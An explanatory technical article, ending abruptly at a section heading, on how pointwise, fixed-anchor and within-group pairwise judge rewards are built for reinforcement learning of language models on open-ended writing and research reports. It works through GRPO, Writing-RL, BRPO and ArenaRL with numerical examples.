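# Fixed-Anchor and Within-Group Pairwise Rewards for Training Models on Open-Ended Writing

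## Why is open-ended writing rewarded by comparison, and what can a text be compared with?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its outputs a numerical reward and making outputs with high rewards more likely. It works most simply where a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. Stories, essays and research reports cannot be checked this way, so developers usually have a second language model judge them, often by comparing two texts and picking the better one. Each new text can be compared with a reference text that existed before training began, or with another text that the model has just written for the same prompt.

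### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy. A training step starts from a prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work". The policy writes several complete answers, often 8 or 16. Each answer is called a sample, and the samples for one prompt form a group. The samples in a group differ because the policy picks each word partly at random.

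A judge, which is another model, then reads the samples, and a fixed rule turns its verdicts into one reward per sample. A formula converts the rewards into advantages, numbers that determine how strongly training should make each sample more or less likely. Finally, the training program updates the policy's parameters so that samples with a positive advantage become more probable and samples with a negative one less probable. The loop repeats with new prompts, usually for hundreds of steps.

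A sample from a research agent includes the work that led to the text. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports. The model produced 8 samples per prompt, each with its own web searches, page visits and final answer, and a 72-billion-parameter model acted as judge.

The usual formula for the advantage comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained an extra network to predict how much reward a prompt would normally bring. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, a paper on training models for creative writing, give the formula as

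Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward of sample i, μ is the mean reward of its group and σ is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

If four stories have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four other stories with rewards of 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88 have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of about 0.022, but their advantages are the same. Subtracting the mean removes the difference in level between the groups, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in spread. If all four rewards in a group were equal, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

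A reward for GRPO therefore only has to reliably distinguish better stories from worse ones among samples that the same model wrote for the same prompt. It doesn't have to measure how good a story is in general.

### Scoring one text at a time

In mathematics, a rule can set the reward at 1 if the answer matches the key and −1 if it does not. Jia and colleagues place tasks on a range from mathematics and code, through questions with loosely structured answers, to creative writing, where no reference answer exists and quality depends on human preference. Two good stories about the lighthouse keeper may not share a single sentence. Research reports contain checkable facts, but Yang and colleagues point out that such reports also draw on many sources and can take many valid forms.

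The simplest substitute for an answer key is pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores each text on its own. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes an early case. The judge was a general language model, prompted to act as an expert rater of summaries and give a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect), which served as the training reward. Other developers train a reward model on human preferences, or give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. All of these methods need few calls to the judge, as few as 8 for a group of 8 samples.

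*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that pointwise scoring fails once the policy becomes good. As training goes on, the samples in a group grow more alike, and a judge that sees them one at a time gives nearly all of them similar high scores, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. The scores are also noisy, because the judge's output is partly random and irrelevant features such as length can affect it.

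To compare the two effects, Zhang and colleagues took the group of samples that a policy had produced for one query during training and scored it in two ways. They first scored each sample once and used the standard deviation across the group to measure how much the samples seemed to differ. Then they scored every sample repeatedly and independently, and measured the noise by how much each sample's scores varied around their own average. The two spreads were about the same size. Since the single-round scores also contain this noise, it could account for most of their spread, which leaves little room for real differences in quality.

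GRPO's formula makes this problem worse. Suppose that four stories all deserve 0.85, but the judge gives them 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88. These are the rewards of the second group above, and they produce advantages as large as those of the group with rewards from 0.2 to 0.8. Training therefore pushes the policy away from the first story and towards the fourth as strongly as if the difference in quality were real.

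A variant named Dr. GRPO omits the division by the group's standard deviation and keeps only the reward minus the group mean, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The four advantages would then run from −0.03 to 0.03, and a group full of noise could no longer move the policy far. But any real difference in that group would shrink by the same factor, leaving the ratio of signal to noise within the group unchanged.

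### How common the problem is

Zhang and colleagues measured the collapse on a single query, so their result shows that it can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Studies of judges outside training suggest that both parts of the problem are widespread.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models each score answers to 5,000 general prompts, 10 times per answer. Even the most consistent judges gave an answer its most frequent score only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale, so ties were frequent. Several judges gave the losing answers in preference pairs an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10. On a ten-point scale, one 70-billion-parameter model scored the answer that GPT-4 preferred higher in 61% of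 pairs and gave both answers the same score in another 27%.

Two further studies measured this noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in the scores came from repeating the scoring. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a measure of faithfulness on which two judges averaged 0.82 and 0.90, close to the band that Zhang and colleagues describe. Ten scorings of the same item had a standard deviation of 0.043, whereas scores spread evenly from 0.8 to 0.9 have a standard deviation of only 0.029. If a writing judge's scores varied as much as those in *MÖVE*, the noise would be larger than the differences between texts in this band.

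However, the scores depend heavily on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two Qwen3 judges put most scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used a broad part of the scale. Zhang and colleagues trained with a Qwen3 model as judge, so some of the crowding they saw may be specific to that family of models. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that judges' scores also shift with the numerical range they are given, even after rescaling to a common range, and that a narrow range led to high disagreement on WritingBench, a benchmark for writing.

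Yang and colleagues make a related case against pointwise scores and add that the same score may mean different things for different prompts. This matters less under GRPO, which compares only samples from the same prompt. The more serious problem is that pointwise scores can fail to separate those samples. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) states that noise harms GRPO when it is large relative to the true gaps within the group. A pointwise score may therefore work well enough early in training, when some samples ignore the task and others fulfil it.

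Pointwise scoring can also be improved. A developer can average several scorings of each sample, but this requires more calls. Girrbach and colleagues avoided the extra calls by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A judge that splits its probability between 8 and 9, for example, might yield 8.4. The result does not change from run to run and seldom ties. This method matched or improved on ordinary scoring at picking the better of two answers, by up to 5 percentage points on average. Pointwise scoring is therefore still useful, and the case for comparison rests on the expectation that a judge will separate two similar texts better when it sees both.

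### Two texts, and two choices of opponent

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts for the same prompt and either says which is better or scores both side by side. Girrbach and colleagues suggest this might help because most answers look strong in isolation, so a judge without a reference tends to be generous. A flat ending is easier to notice next to a better one. However, comparison can also lead a judge to favour a text because it comes first or second. A judge that must always name a winner will also rank one of two equally good stories above the other. *Discretizing Reward Models* calls the corresponding fault in reward models oversensitivity, and warns that a policy can learn to exploit such false differences.

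Rewarding a group of samples by comparison requires choosing which texts to compare. Let A, B, C and D be four stories sampled for the lighthouse prompt, and let R be a story for the same prompt that a person or a model wrote before training.

```
Fixed anchor              Within the group

A against R               A against B, C and D
B against R               B against C and D
C against R               C against D
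D against R
```

On the left, every sample is compared with R, a fixed anchor that stays the same while the policy learns. On the right, the samples are compared with one another, here in a round robin, which pairs each sample with every other. With 4 samples, the anchor needs 4 comparisons and the round robin needs 6. With 8 samples, the anchor needs 8 and the round robin needs 28.

Suppose the judge consistently ranks five stories, from best to worst, as A, B, R, C, D, where R is the fixed anchor and the other four are the group. If a win against the anchor counts 1 and a loss 0, then A, B, C and D receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If each sample's reward is instead its win rate in a round robin against the rest of the group, they receive 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. Both sets of rewards can go into the GRPO formula unchanged. A developer can also choose an intermediate design, either replacing the anchor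 during training (a moving anchor) or picking one sample of the group as the opponent for the others, as Jia and colleagues do.

Against the anchor, A's reward depends only on A, R and the judge's noise. In the round robin, it depends on how good B, C and D are instead of on R, and the four win rates always add up to 2 if there are no ties. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this difference affects GRPO itself. GRPO subtracts the group mean, usually on the grounds that this reduces random variation without changing the average direction of the update. That reasoning holds when each sample's reward depends on that sample alone, but not when it depends on the rest of the group.

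### From wins to strengths

A comparison reports only a winner, or at best a margin. The standard way to get from wins to quality is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each text has one hidden strength s, and that the difference in strength fixes the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Two texts of equal strength each win half the time. A lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger text a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. If the assumption holds, the sample most likely to beat R is also the one most likely to beat the other samples, and the choice of opponent affects only how much we learn from each comparison. If preferences are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of strengths can describe them, and the choice of opponent can change the ranking.

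This formula came into language model training through pointwise rewards. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of summaries of a Reddit post and asked which was better. They used these choices to train a reward model that scores each summary separately, so that the difference between two scores predicts the log odds that a person will prefer the first summary. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored one summary at a time.

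Only differences between scores count in that training, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the researchers could choose the zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries in their data averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, did the same with demonstration answers written by hired labelers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had instead set the zero point using outputs of the policy before reinforcement learning. With the zero point based on human-written texts, a positive reward meant that a text scored above their average. Stiennon and colleagues also compared their models' summaries with the references. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references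 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large trained without human feedback.

These references influenced training much less than a fixed anchor does. They supplied one constant for the whole dataset, and the reward model never compared a new summary with the human summary of the same post. Under GRPO the constant would have no effect, because subtracting the group mean cancels it. The judge's input for each prompt includes a fixed anchor, so changing the anchor can change the verdict on the same sample.

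## How does a reward for beating a fixed reference text work?

In the simplest reward based on a fixed anchor, a sample receives 1 if it beats the anchor, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses. The policy is given the prompt but not the anchor, so it can't copy the anchor's wording. The rewards only reinforce whichever of its own ways of writing tend to win. The developer does most of the design work before training, when choosing the prompts and writing or collecting the anchors.

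### Writing-RL step by step

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could further improve how models of 7 to 14 billion parameters write long texts, from fiction to academic and legal documents. The models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers.

They first collected five texts for each prompt in two existing datasets. One came from the policy before reinforcement learning, and the others came from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A model trained to grade writing then scored each text separately on several criteria written for that prompt, and the average became the text's score.

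Lei and colleagues used these scores to choose which prompts to keep. They measured how much the policy could learn from a prompt by subtracting the score of the policy's text from the highest score among the four other texts. If the policy's text scored 72 out of 100 and the best other text 86, the gap was 14. They discarded prompts on which all the other models did badly, since such prompts are often faulty, and kept from each dataset the 1,500 prompts with the largest gaps.

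To test this step, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts from WritingBench. The model scored 85.91 on the benchmark when trained on all the prompts, 86.29 when trained on the most difficult ones, and 86.98 when trained on those with the largest gaps. However, the gaps come from noisy pointwise scores, so some prompts will be selected only because the grader underrated the policy's text.

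Qwen-Plus judged each sample during training. It received the prompt, the criteria, the anchor and the sample, wrote a short explanation, and then named a winner or declared a tie. Under its instructions, a text with severe repetition should lose. The sample always came after the anchor, so one call per sample was enough.

Most of the runs used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO. The policy wrote one sample per prompt at each step, which is possible because an anchor reward doesn't need a group. A run with GRPO averaged 84.51, almost the same as PPO's 84.49. In the full method, Lei and colleagues replaced an anchor with a stronger one once the policy had beaten it, so their main results come from anchors that changed during training.

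### What Writing-RL achieved

The average score over three writing benchmarks rose from 82.17 to 84.49 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 85.99 to 88.53 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 84.04 to 87.29 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The smaller Qwen model gained 3.5 points on WritingBench and 3.0 on a creative writing benchmark, but only 0.5 on LongBench-Write, where it had started at 92.56.

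Imitating the references helped the models less than being rewarded for beating them. When Lei and colleagues continued supervised fine-tuning on high-quality references from the same dataset, the smaller Qwen model scored 82.00 and the Llama model 84.07, almost exactly their starting scores. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than GPT-4o (85.60) and Qwen-Plus (83.27), which had written some of its anchors.

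Judge models produced all of these scores, but Lei and colleagues deliberately used a different judge for training. Human annotators also compared the trained models' texts with those of the best supervised competitors on 100 prompts, and they chose the trained models' texts more often. In a separate check on 300 pairs of texts, Qwen-Plus had an agreement of 0.75 with the majority vote of five annotators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 0.82 but cost far more. Replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the training judge lowered the average only from 84.49 to 84.30.

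Generating the four outside models' texts cost about $609, more than half of it for Claude, and running the policy and the grader took 76 GPU hours. A developer does this once and can reuse the data. Each training run cost about $54 in judge calls and used 8 GPUs for 24 hours. With 32 samples per step and about 400 steps, a run makes roughly 12,800 calls, at less than half a cent each.

### Does the gain come from comparing or from having a reference?

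Lei and colleagues also compared their reward with pointwise scoring, using one fixed anchor per prompt, written by Qwen-Plus. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 83.71 on WritingBench before reinforcement learning, 84.50 after training with pointwise scores and 86.98 after training with pairwise verdicts. They evaluated each model three times, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.23. These measure variation between evaluations of the same model, not between repeated training runs.

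Unlike the pointwise judge, the pairwise judge saw a reference and compared the sample with it. The extra 2.5 points could come from comparing two texts, from seeing a good answer to the same prompt, or from both.

Two further training runs could separate these explanations. In one, the judge would see the reference but score only the sample. In the other, it would compare the policy's samples with each other, without an outside text. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) comes close to the first design, in that GPT-4.1 saw a fixed reference paragraph while scoring other paragraphs from 1 to 10. However, the writing model's parameters never changed. It improved by using its earlier attempts and their scores, which were in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't establish which explanation holds for training.

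### Other ways to choose the anchor

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), MiniMax's report on its large reasoning model, describes a very similar reward. For creative writing and other tasks without a checkable answer, a judge compared each of the model's answers with a reference and gave −1 if the answer was worse, 0 if it was similar and 1 if it was better. Under GRPO, this scale would produce the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1.

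To choose its references, MiniMax had several internal and external models answer each prompt. After a quality check, the judge scored the answers in a Swiss tournament, which usually pairs entrants with similar records in each round. The result determined the "most suitable" reference, which was not necessarily the strongest. These tasks belonged to a general set of 25,000 within a mix of more than 150,000 tasks, most of them in mathematics, logic and programming. The model's overall results therefore provide little evidence about this reward.

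The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, covers conversational prompts that ask for general knowledge or advice. Reflection had several models write candidate anchors and ranked the models in a fixed order of priority. For each prompt, it used the first candidate that passed checks for factual accuracy and for being up to date. It dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed. These checks would also matter for research reports, where an anchor with confident errors could look better than a correct sample.

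A prompt can also have several anchors. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew them from a fixed reference policy, a model that training does not update, and rewarded each sample in proportion to the number of anchors it beat. With four anchors, four stories that beat 4, 3, 1 and 0 of them would each receive a different reward. With a single anchor, the first two might receive the same one.

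Wang and colleagues present this method as requiring less computation than ranking the samples against one another, but that depends on the number of anchors. For a group of 8 samples, a round robin takes 28 comparisons, while using three anchors takes 24, four takes 32 and eight takes 64. In their experiments, results improved as they added anchors, with large gains by 8 or 16 and no further benefit at 256. Getting those gains with a group of 8 therefore takes more comparisons than a round robin.

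### Graded rewards

A verdict of win, tie or loss does not record how clearly a text won. Several graded rewards keep some of that information.

The judge in the *Beam Model Technical Report* chose one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, and the developers mapped these to numbers between 0 and 1. With equal steps, the levels would map to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Alternatively, the judge can score both texts side by side. The reward can then be the margin (the sample's score minus the anchor's) or the sample's score divided by the sum of the two scores.

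Suppose the judge scores four lighthouse stories next to the anchor R, and gives R 7.5 out of 10 each time. Suppose also that it would rate A's win and D's loss as strong. The table gives the rewards, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

| Story | Score | Win or loss | Five levels | Margin | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.26) | 1.5 (1.18) | 0.545 (1.09) |
| B | 8.0 | 1 (1.00) | 0.75 (0.63) | 0.5 (0.51) | 0.516 (0.55) |
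| C | 7.0 | 0 (−1.00) | 0.25 (−0.63) | −0.5 (−0.17) | 0.483 (−0.06) |
| D | 5.0 | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.26) | −2.5 (−1.52) | 0.400 (−1.58) |

With a win-or-loss reward, training pushes A and B up equally and C and D down equally. The graded rewards favour A over B and push D down hardest. The margin and the share give similar advantages even though their raw values differ greatly.

In this example, the margin has no advantage over the plain scores, because the anchor always scores 7.5 and subtracting the group mean cancels a constant. The margin becomes useful when the judge's standard shifts between calls. If the judge scored both texts one point higher in the call for C, C would get 8.0 and R would get 8.5. C's plain score would then equal B's, but its margin would still be −0.5 and its share would only move from 0.483 to 0.485. The margin fully corrects for a shift that adds a point to both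 scores, while the share fully corrects for one that raises both by the same percentage. Neither helps when the anchor's score varies independently of the sample's, because the anchor then adds its own noise.

A developer can also use the probability that the judge assigns to the sample winning. This has worked poorly, although it seems to offer the finest scale. Wang and colleagues explain that when a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the probabilities often collapse and no longer reflect how much better one text is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same fault, with near-maximal rewards for marginal differences or none at all. Beam's developers found that verdicts worked better than these probabilities and better than pointwise scores, which used only about a quarter of the reward range within a group.

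In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the model trained with the probability reward scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, while the model trained by counting wins against fixed anchors scored 35.8%. But the two runs also had different opponents, because the probability reward compared each sample with the current policy's own most likely answer, which changes during training.

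### Reference reports for research agents

*FS-Researcher* (2026) describes DeepConsult, an evaluation of research reports that uses reference texts. A judge compares an agent's report with a baseline report, commonly one from OpenAI's Deep Research, and records a win, tie or loss.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, use a graded score. Their benchmark has 100 research tasks written by experts. For each task, a judge model sets weights for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and writes detailed criteria for each. It then reads the agent's report and a reference report together and scores both on every criterion. The weighted averages give each report an overall score S, and the final score is

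S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

Suppose the four weights are 0.3, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.15. A report that scores 7, 6, 9 and 8 has an overall score of 7.2. If the reference scores 8 throughout, the report's final score is 7.2 / (7.2 + 8), or about 0.47. A report with the same overall score as the reference would get 0.5, and one with half the reference's score would get 0.33.

The references came from the version of Gemini Deep Research available in April 2025. When Du and colleagues evaluated the same product as an agent, it scored 48.88 out of 100, close to the 50 expected from comparing it with itself. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 46.98, which corresponds to about 89% of the reference's score.

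Du and colleagues also tested their method without the reference. On 50 tasks with reports from four agents, the full method agreed with experts about which of two reports was better in 71.3% of cases. Without the reference, agreement fell to 66.6%. The experts agreed with one another in 68.4% of cases. Because the judge gave scores in both conditions, this result helps with the question that Writing-RL left open. Seeing a reference seems to improve a judge's scores even when the judge isn't asked to pick a winner. The evidence is limited because reports from four different agents probably differ more than samples from one policy.

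The same formula could serve as a training reward, with one prepared report per task as the anchor. Du and colleagues used a judge that cost about 13 cents per query. At that price, the 12,800 judgements in a run like Writing-RL's would cost about $1,660 instead of $54, so a developer would probably want a cheaper judge.

### What the anchor supplies

With simple verdicts, the policy learns from a group only if some samples do better against the anchor than others. The developer's choice of who writes the anchor therefore sets the level of quality at which training separates samples. The developers of Beam used this choice to set task difficulty, and Lei and colleagues found that anchors could be too weak or too strong.

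A fixed reference also keeps judging simple. The judge needs only one call per sample, and it can start as soon as the policy finishes that sample, without waiting for the rest of the group. This is convenient for research agents, whose samples may take very different amounts of time.

Developers can also use the win rate against the anchor to track progress during training. If the policy wins 30% of its comparisons at step 100 and 55% at step 300, on the same prompts and against the same anchors, it has improved by the judge's standard. A round robin within a group can't show this, because the group's average win rate is always one half.

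Rewards and win rates from different points in training are comparable only if the anchors and the judge stay the same. When Lei and colleagues replaced a beaten anchor, the policy's win rate could fall even though its writing had not become worse. MiniMax adjusted its judge during training whenever the model began to write longer answers without improving them, so a reward of 1 might not mean the same thing before and after an adjustment.

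Published benchmark scores have this problem too. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) evaluates its agent with Du and colleagues' formula and still uses the reference reports from April 2025. *Dr.Credit* (2026) reports scores on the same benchmark but uses Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as judge instead of Du and colleagues' Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an agent's score in *Dr.Credit* differs from one in the original paper, the difference may therefore come partly from the judge.

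## How does comparison among the model's own samples work?

A within-group reward needs no outside texts because a judge compares the several samples that the policy already writes for each prompt. The developer has to supply only the prompts and the judge. The methods differ in which pairs the judge compares and how its verdicts become rewards. In the simplest method, the judge compares every sample in the group with the same opponent.

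### One random sample as the opponent

Jia and colleagues call their algorithm Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). For each group of samples written for a prompt, the training program picks one at random as the reference, and the judge compares the others with it.

The judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of texts whose better text was already known. It reads two texts, writes criteria suited to that pair, criticises both texts and then gives each a score between 0 and 10. During training, its reward was 1 for scoring the better text higher and −1 for scoring it lower. If it scored the better text higher by less than 2 points, the reward shrank in proportion, so a correct verdict of 7.5 against 7 received only 0.25. This encouraged the judge to give the two texts clearly different scores.

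In BRPO, a sample receives 1 if it scores higher than the opponent and −1 otherwise. If the developer has the judge vote several times on each pair, the sample must win every vote to receive 1. With two votes, a sample exactly as good as the opponent would receive 1 only a quarter of the time, assuming the votes are independent and each is equally likely to go either way.

BRPO uses these rewards directly as the advantages, without applying the GRPO formula. Suppose that 12 of 16 samples receive 1 and 4 receive −1. BRPO gives every sample the same weight, making the 12 more likely and the 4 less likely. GRPO would turn the same rewards into advantages of 0.58 and −1.73, so that the total weight is equal in both directions.

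A random opponent may happen to be the best or the worst text in the group, and then nearly all the rewards are the same. Jia and colleagues also worry that the opponent may contain some superficial feature to which the judge overreacts, and that the policy would learn from that feature. They therefore drop a prompt from the training step if

|R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G| / G > 0.6

where R₁ to R_G are the rewards of the G samples. In a group of 16, this removes every case in which 13 or more samples have the same reward. The rule can be expensive. If the judge ranked 16 samples without error or ties, a group would survive only when its opponent came between 5th and 13th place. The program would throw away 7 groups out of 16, after the policy had written the samples and the judge had read them.

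### Do BRPO's advantages average zero?

Jia and colleagues state that BRPO's advantages have an expected value of zero, which is why they leave out GRPO's normalization. To test this claim, suppose the judge always ranks four samples, from best to worst, as A, B, C and D. The sample chosen as the opponent cannot score higher than itself, so its reward is −1. The table shows the advantages for each choice of opponent.

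| Opponent | A | B | C | D | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Average over opponents | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |

The overall average is −1/4 because each pair of different samples contributes one win and one loss over the four choices, but a sample's match with itself contributes only a loss. With N samples the average is −1/N, or −1/16 for the group size that Jia and colleagues use as their example. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) count a text's match with itself as 0, which would make the average here zero.

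The rule against lopsided groups happens to make the claim true in this example. It removes the first row, where all four advantages are −1, and leaves rows with averages of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which average to 0. The same happens with 16 perfectly ranked samples, because the remaining groups have between 4 and 12 winners, with an average of 8. Ties upset this balance, since a tied sample receives −1 whichever of the two texts is the opponent. Requiring several unanimous votes has a similar effect.

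The error probably does little harm. Subtracting the same small amount from every advantage pushes all samples down equally, and these pushes roughly cancel over many groups because the policy cannot make all its possible outputs less likely at once. More strangely, the opponent always receives −1, however good it is, so the method pushes B down in the second row even though it is the second-best story. B's advantage averages zero only because other groups use other opponents.

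### Every sample against every other

The averages in the bottom row of the table fall in equal steps from A to D. A round robin produces the same even spacing in a single training step but requires 6 comparisons instead of 3. Each sample's reward is its number of wins divided by its number of opponents, N − 1. For 8 samples that the judge ranks consistently, the rewards are 1, 0.86, 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.

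Jia and colleagues decided against ranking the whole group, arguing that a consistent ranking from pairwise verdicts would require an additional pointwise reward model. Counting wins avoids the extra model, but two samples can tie.

Before the win-rate reward was used for writing, Swamy and colleagues proposed it as a general method for learning from preferences and tested it on continuous control tasks. *REBEL* (2024) describes how to apply it to language models: sample at least two completions from the current policy, compare each pair and use each completion's win rate as its reward. The other samples represent what the policy might have written, so a sample that beats 5 of its 7 opponents would probably beat most new samples from the same policy. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also uses a finite set of samples to estimate how often a text would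 beat the current policy.

A developer still has to decide how to handle ties. In Zhang and colleagues' round robin, a sample gets credit only for scoring higher than its opponent, so a tie counts as a loss for both texts. The judge in *MatrixReward* (2026) compares two texts on one criterion at a time, and a tie gives each text half a win. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) requires the judge to choose a winner but shows it each pair in both orders, and records a tie if the two verdicts disagree. In the round robin that Yang and colleagues used as a baseline for their own method, the judge saw each pair once and had to name a winner, so ties were impossible.

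A failed call to the judge matters more here than in a comparison against an anchor, because it affects the rewards of two samples instead of one. *MatrixReward* allows up to three attempts at a valid verdict. If a required call still fails, every sample in the group receives the same neutral reward, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The main drawback of a round robin is the number of comparisons, which grows as N(N − 1)/2, from 28 for 8 samples to 120 for 16. One way to reduce this number is to compare samples only when another reward fails to distinguish them. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a method for training models on open-ended medical questions, does this when all 8 samples in a group have exactly equal rewards. The program splits the group at random into four pairs, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. A preference counts only if both verdicts agree. This takes 4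 comparisons, or 8 calls to the judge, but gives no information about how samples from different pairs compare.

### A greedy sample as a moving anchor

Zhang and colleagues tested four tournament formats that need less computation against the round robin in their method, ArenaRL. The judge receives each sample's reasoning, tool calls and final answer. It scores both samples, then scores them again in reverse order, and the program adds up each sample's two scores.

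The format that needs the fewest comparisons uses one sample as an anchor for the rest. The policy generates the anchor by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. It generates the other N − 1 samples with some randomness so that they differ. The judge compares each of them with the anchor, which takes 7 comparisons in a group of 8. Each random sample gets one score, and the anchor gets the average of its seven scores. Sorting the resulting eight scores ranks the whole group.

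This ranking uses each sample's own score, not its margin over the anchor. If the judge scores both texts too generously in one comparison, that sample rises in the ranking. Ranking by margin would remove this error.

### A seeded bracket of eight

Zhang and colleagues finally chose seeded single elimination, which adds a knockout tournament to the greedy anchor. With random pairings, the two best samples might meet in the first round, and one would be eliminated immediately. Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba laboratory that released ArenaRL's code, says the purpose of seeding is to prevent such early meetings.

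The comparisons with the greedy sample supply the seeds. Suppose that eight stories have these scores, which are averages of the two orders on a scale of 10:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (greedy) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

The program pairs the highest seed with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Seeds 1 and 2 go into opposite halves of the bracket, so they can meet only in the final. The matches might go as follows.

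| Round | Match | Scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Seed 1 v seed 8 | 8.5–6.2 | Seed 1 |
| First round | Seed 3 v seed 6 | 7.7–8.0 | Seed 6 |
| First round | Seed 4 v seed 5 | 8.0–7.4 | Seed 4 |
| First round | Seed 2 v seed 7 | 8.3–7.0 | Seed 2 |
| Semi-final | Seed 1 v seed 6 | 8.4–7.8 | Seed 1 |
| Semi-final | Seed 4 v seed 2 | 7.8–8.2 | Seed 2 |
| Final | Seed 1 v seed 2 | 8.1–8.3 | Seed 2 |

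Seed 2 finishes first and seed 1 second. Among the others, stories that lost in a later round place higher, and total scores, including the seeding score, separate those that lost in the same round. Seed 4 finishes third with 7.9 + 8.0 + 7.8 = 23.7, and seed 6 finishes fourth with 7.3 + 8.0 + 7.8 = 23.1. The four stories that lost in the first round finish in the order seed 3, seed 5, seed 7, seed 8.

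The seeding takes 7 comparisons. The knockout takes another 7, because each match eliminates one story and only one can remain. Some knockout matches repeat comparisons from the seeding. The judge compares the greedy story with seed 5 and seed 2 in both stages.

### From places to advantages

ArenaRL converts the places into rewards with the formula

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

where the winner has rank 0 and the last sample has rank N − 1. The usual GRPO formula then gives the advantages. The eight rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.327.

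| Rank | Story | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seed 2 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 1 | Seed 1 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| 2 | Seed 4 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Seed 6 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Seed 3 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 5 | Seed 5 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| 6 | Seed 7 | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| 7 | Seed 8 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

Losing one close match greatly lowers seed 3's reward. Its average score of 7.9 is higher than seed 6's 7.7, but it finishes below seed 6, and training makes the model less likely to produce it. If it had won that match and scored similarly in the semi-final, it would have finished third with a reward of 0.71. In a round robin of eight, changing one verdict changes a sample's win rate by only 0.14.

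Every group of eight receives the same set of rewards, however much the stories differ in quality. Eight nearly identical stories receive advantages from −1.53 to 1.53, just like a group with one excellent story and several failures. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, groups would still receive the same advantages as each other, because all groups of the same size have the same standard deviation. The judge's reliability determines how much of the spread in rewards reflects quality.

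### Double elimination and the Swiss system

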